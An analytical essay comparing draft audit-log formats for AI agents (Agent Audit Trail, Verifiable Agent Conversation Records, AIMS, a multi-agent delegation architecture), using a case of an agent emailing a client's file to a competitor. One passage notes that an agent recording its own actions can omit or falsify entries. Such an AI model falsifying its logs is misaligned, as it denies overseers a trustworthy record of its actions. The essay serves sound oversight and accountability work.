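The draft's claims about the law are unreliable. It states that Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the adopted article contains no such requirement. It applies the list of fields for biometric identification to AI systems in general, and it gives a start date of August 2026, which was already outdated when Sharif published the revision. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the planned standard on AI logging, as a standard on life-cycle processes. The draft's compliance checklist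 is therefore not reliable evidence that a firm meets the Act's requirements.

### Verifiable Agent Conversation Records

The format that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, proposed in February takes nearly the opposite approach to content. It keeps the whole session: messages, tool calls, tool results, any available reasoning and system events. A tool call must include the tool's name and its arguments. This is a valid entry for the email:

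`{"type":"tool-call","name":"send_email","input":{"to":"office@competitor.example","file":"weiss-income.xlsx"}}`

The auditor can see at once where the file went. The entry doesn't show when, because timestamps are optional. The identifier that links a call to its result is also optional. Birkholz and colleagues say elsewhere in the draft that records must support precise times, so the schema is weaker than their own requirements.

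The schema is written in CDDL, a language for describing the structure of JSON and CBOR data. A program can use the schema to check whether a record has the required fields with the right types. Each session record includes the schema's version number. It must also name the model and its provider, which Agent Audit Trail leaves optional.

The schema is deliberately loose, so that developers can translate the logs of existing products into it. A tool's arguments can have any structure, developers can invent types of system event, and almost every part of a record accepts extra fields. A program can therefore find every tool call, but it can't identify which argument is the recipient without information about the tool. The draft also has a field for the software that translated the log, since a translation error could change what the auditor reads.

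The draft's definition of a time contradicts itself. A time can be text or a number, and the draft defines the number as seconds since the start of 1970 in one place and as milliseconds in two others. The November email's time, 1793714520, is 2:02 p.m. on 3 November 2026 if read as seconds, but falls on 21 January 1970 if read as milliseconds. An auditor would notice an error that large, but a program that selects records by date would leave the email out without warning.

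An employee's approval could appear as a message of type "user" that reads "yes, send it". The definition of this type covers messages from a human "or upstream agent", so the type alone doesn't prove that a person wrote the message. No standard field identifies the person. The draft has a contributor field with the values human, AI, mixed and unknown, but it applies to lines of code and has no place for a name.

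### One signature for a whole session

Agent Audit Trail chains its records, while this format puts a single signature on the whole session record. The signature uses COSE, as SCITT's signed statements do, so a firm can register the record with a transparency service and attach the receipt. Birkholz and colleagues point out that nobody can detect changes made before signing. They require software that builds a record gradually to sign it at the end of the conversation or at defined checkpoints, but the firm can still rewrite the entries until then.

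The signature doesn't cover the *unprotected header*, a part of the file that contains a summary with the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start and end times. Birkholz and colleagues put the summary there so that software can read it without opening the full record. But anyone can change it without invalidating the signature, so an auditor who sorts sessions by the dates in the summary should check them against the signed record.

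A single signature over the whole session makes erasure difficult. If the firm removes Weiss's income from one tool result, the signature is no longer valid. The firm could sign the shortened version, but an auditor would then have to trust that it removed nothing else. Birkholz and colleagues suggest keeping personal data separate from the audit data and using cryptographic commitments, but they don't define a way to do either. They also recommend rules for redacting sensitive content, such as passwords, before it enters the record.

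An acknowledged limitation of the format is that an agent controlling its own recording can leave out or falsify entries. The format can name the recording tool, which helps an auditor decide how far to trust it, but doesn't require the tool to be separate from the agent.

### What AIMS requires

AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, has the best standing of the AI-specific drafts. It began as an individual draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, whose authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on the identity of running software, known as WIMSE, has since adopted it. AIMS mostly explains how to apply existing identity standards to agents, but one section covers logs. In the version of July 2026, Kasselman and colleagues required audit events to record at least the following:

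| Minimum content | For the November email |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | The document agent |
| The user or system it acts for, if any | The employee |
| Resource or tool | The email tool |
| Action requested and authorization decision | "Send", allowed |
| Time and a correlation identifier | 2:02 p.m. and a request number |
| Any risk assessment that influenced the decision | The agent's security status |
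| Any later revocation or other remedy, with its cause | None |

The list leaves out the action's arguments. A firm could read "action requested" broadly enough to include the recipient and the file, but a record that contains only "send email" would also comply. That record would be the same whether the file went to Weiss or to her competitor. The list also leaves out the result, so a compliant record could show that the email was permitted but not whether it was sent. Kasselman and colleagues, however, recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of actions. The working group may have changed the list since July.

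The omission makes some sense in a document about authorization, because arguments are often sensitive and the software that grants access may never receive them. But AIMS also requires that a user's confirmation be tied to a grant from the authorization server. If the log doesn't show what the grant covered, an auditor can't check whether the agent stayed within it.

AIMS and the Agent Audit Trail draft both require audit records to be tamper-evident, but only Agent Audit Trail prescribes a method and a record format. Two firms could therefore both comply with AIMS and produce logs that no single program can read. AIMS also leaves retention to each firm's security policy.

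*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes an addition that would partly fill the gap. Before the agent acts, the software signs a "permit" that commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request. A later "closure record" contains the hash of the request that the software recorded sending. If someone changed the recipient between approval and sending, the two records would not match. The auditor would still need a copy of the request to find out who the recipient was.

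### When several agents pass on a task

A single firm's log is less useful when agents from different companies work together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and wants to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

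In their design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service write their own records. Every request carries a shared trace identifier, so that an auditor can put the records together afterwards. The version that Kühlewind and Birkholz published in May describes four types:

- *Interaction records* hold what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- *Action records* describe calls to tools and services, at the point where they took effect.
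- *Delegation records* show which authority one agent passed to another, and with what limits.
- *Authorization transition records* show each change in what an agent may do.

This is the only one of the four AI-specific designs that routinely has outside parties write records. If the booking agency's agent claims that it asked for economy class, the airline's record can contradict it. The method fails if the airline refuses to keep records or all the parties collude, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge.

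Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records have the same weakness as AIMS. One shows that an agent created a calendar event but not the event's date or guests. In another, a user's approval widens the agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. The same kind of approval for the document agent would give it general permission to send email and would not name the recipient or the file. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, so a later version could fix this.

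A shared identifier also reduces privacy, because the services along the chain can use it to link one user's activities. The May version suggests using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a code when a request leaves a company.

The September version adds a way to store records without a separate auditing service. Each agent keeps its own store and also sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The other agent's store then holds a copy that the first agent's operator can't edit. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

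### Why the architecture isn't yet a format

The architecture leaves eleven pieces of work for later specifications, including the data model for the records. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made to the IETF in May, for a session to discuss a working group that would write them. One aim in the proposed charter was that audit data should remain "interpretable across systems without shared assumptions", which is close to a definition of self-description. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work on the architecture draft has continued, but no working group is responsible for the formats it needs.

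Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for delegating credentials, also raised a practical objection to the charter. Sweeney pointed out that consumers will send agents to ordinary shopping sites, many of which recognise a visitor only by a session cookie and have none of the authorization servers that the proposal relies on. The site may not know that an agent is acting for someone. Sweeney asked for a receipt that is tied to the content of the action and works however the site handles logins. Sweeney has a commercial interest in such a receipt, but it would also have included the arguments that the sample records leave out.

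### Events before the agent runs

Logs in all these formats begin when an agent starts work. If the document agent sent the file because of a badly tested model update, its session log can at most identify the model, not who released it. *Audit trails for accountability in large language models* (Ojewale et al., 2026) extends the audit trail to a model's training and release. A firm that uses another company's model would have to ask that company for these records.

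### The formats side by side

| Format | Required content for a tool call | Self-description | Detection of changes | Writers other than the audited party | Erasure | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog with signatures | Nothing specific | Labelled values are optional | Signed hashes of recent messages | Not required | No method | Published standards |
| PROV | Nothing specific | Web identifier for each term | None | Not required | No method | Published standard |
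| OCSF | Time, class, activity, severity | Public schema; version in each event | None | Not required | No method | Published industry schema |
| Agent Audit Trail | Tool, hash of arguments, time, outcome | Definitions in prose; no format version in records | Hash chain; optional signatures and timestamps | Recommended from level L2 | Tombstones | Individual draft |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Tool and full arguments, but no time | CDDL schema; version in each session record | One signature per session record; optional receipts | Not required | No method for one entry | Individual draft; February version expired in August |
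| AIMS | Agent, tool, action, decision and time, but no arguments | No record format | Required, by any method | Not specified | No method | Working-group draft |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Not yet fixed | Data model still to come | Optional transparency log and attestation | Users' software, agents and services each write records | Left to later guidance | Individual draft |

For the November email, the conversation format would be the most useful of the four AI-specific designs, because only it guarantees a record of the recipient's address. The firm would have to add times, a field for the approver, a checkpoint outside the firm and a way to erase Weiss's data. If the firm started from Agent Audit Trail instead, it would already have the times and a chain, but would need to store the arguments elsewhere.

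### Evidence of adoption

The general formats have the most users. Syslog is part of most operating systems and network equipment, though its signing extension never became common. Amazon's Security Lake product converts logs to OCSF. Among conventions made for AI, OpenTelemetry's have the clearest evidence of use, since several coding assistants already use them to export data. However, these conventions do not protect logs against changes.

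The evidence that Agent Audit Trail has been implemented is a sentence in which Sharif thanks independent implementers for building production code on the first version. Sharif doesn't name them or say how many there were. The conversation format has identifiers for the native logs of five coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini's, which suggests it was designed with real logs in mind. The identifiers don't show that the tools' makers have adopted the format, and its authors say they haven't yet tested the part on file changes against real sessions.

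AIMS has a working group, and at least two other drafts build on it. One of them, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), is by an Anthropic employee and adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. It concerns how those agents obtain access, so it is evidence of interest in AIMS as an identity system rather than in its list of audit fields. Current agent frameworks are still far from what these proposals describe. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

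### What competing drafts cost

Some of the drafts complement each other rather than compete. Birkholz helped write the conversation format, the delegation architecture and SCITT, and designed them to work together. The conversation format is the architecture's main candidate for interaction records. Munoz's permits are meant to supplement AIMS.

Agent Audit Trail and the conversation format overlap, and a vendor that supports both has to write and test two sets of records. An auditor who searches for emails has to look for `tool_name` in one and `name` in the other. The number of formats is still growing. Other proposals include PALA-1 (for disconnected devices), the Decision Event Schema, the Linux Foundation's TRACE, AIVS and AGTP-LOG.

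Software could translate a record between formats only if the record contains what the other format requires. Suppose the client's auditor uses the conversation format and the firm uses Agent Audit Trail. The auditor's format requires the email's arguments, but the firm's records have only their hash, so no program can convert them. In the other direction, a program can hash the arguments, but it may have to invent a time, a trust level and a phase. If it fills in "post_execution" by default, an auditor will assume that the phase was recorded.

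Translating records into another format also removes their tamper evidence, because the original hashes and signatures don't match the new bytes, so the firm has to keep the original records too. Until one format becomes standard, it is safest to store each action's full arguments, encrypted with a separate key, along with the time and the approver. The firm can later use these to produce most of the other formats' records, which it couldn't do from hashes alone.
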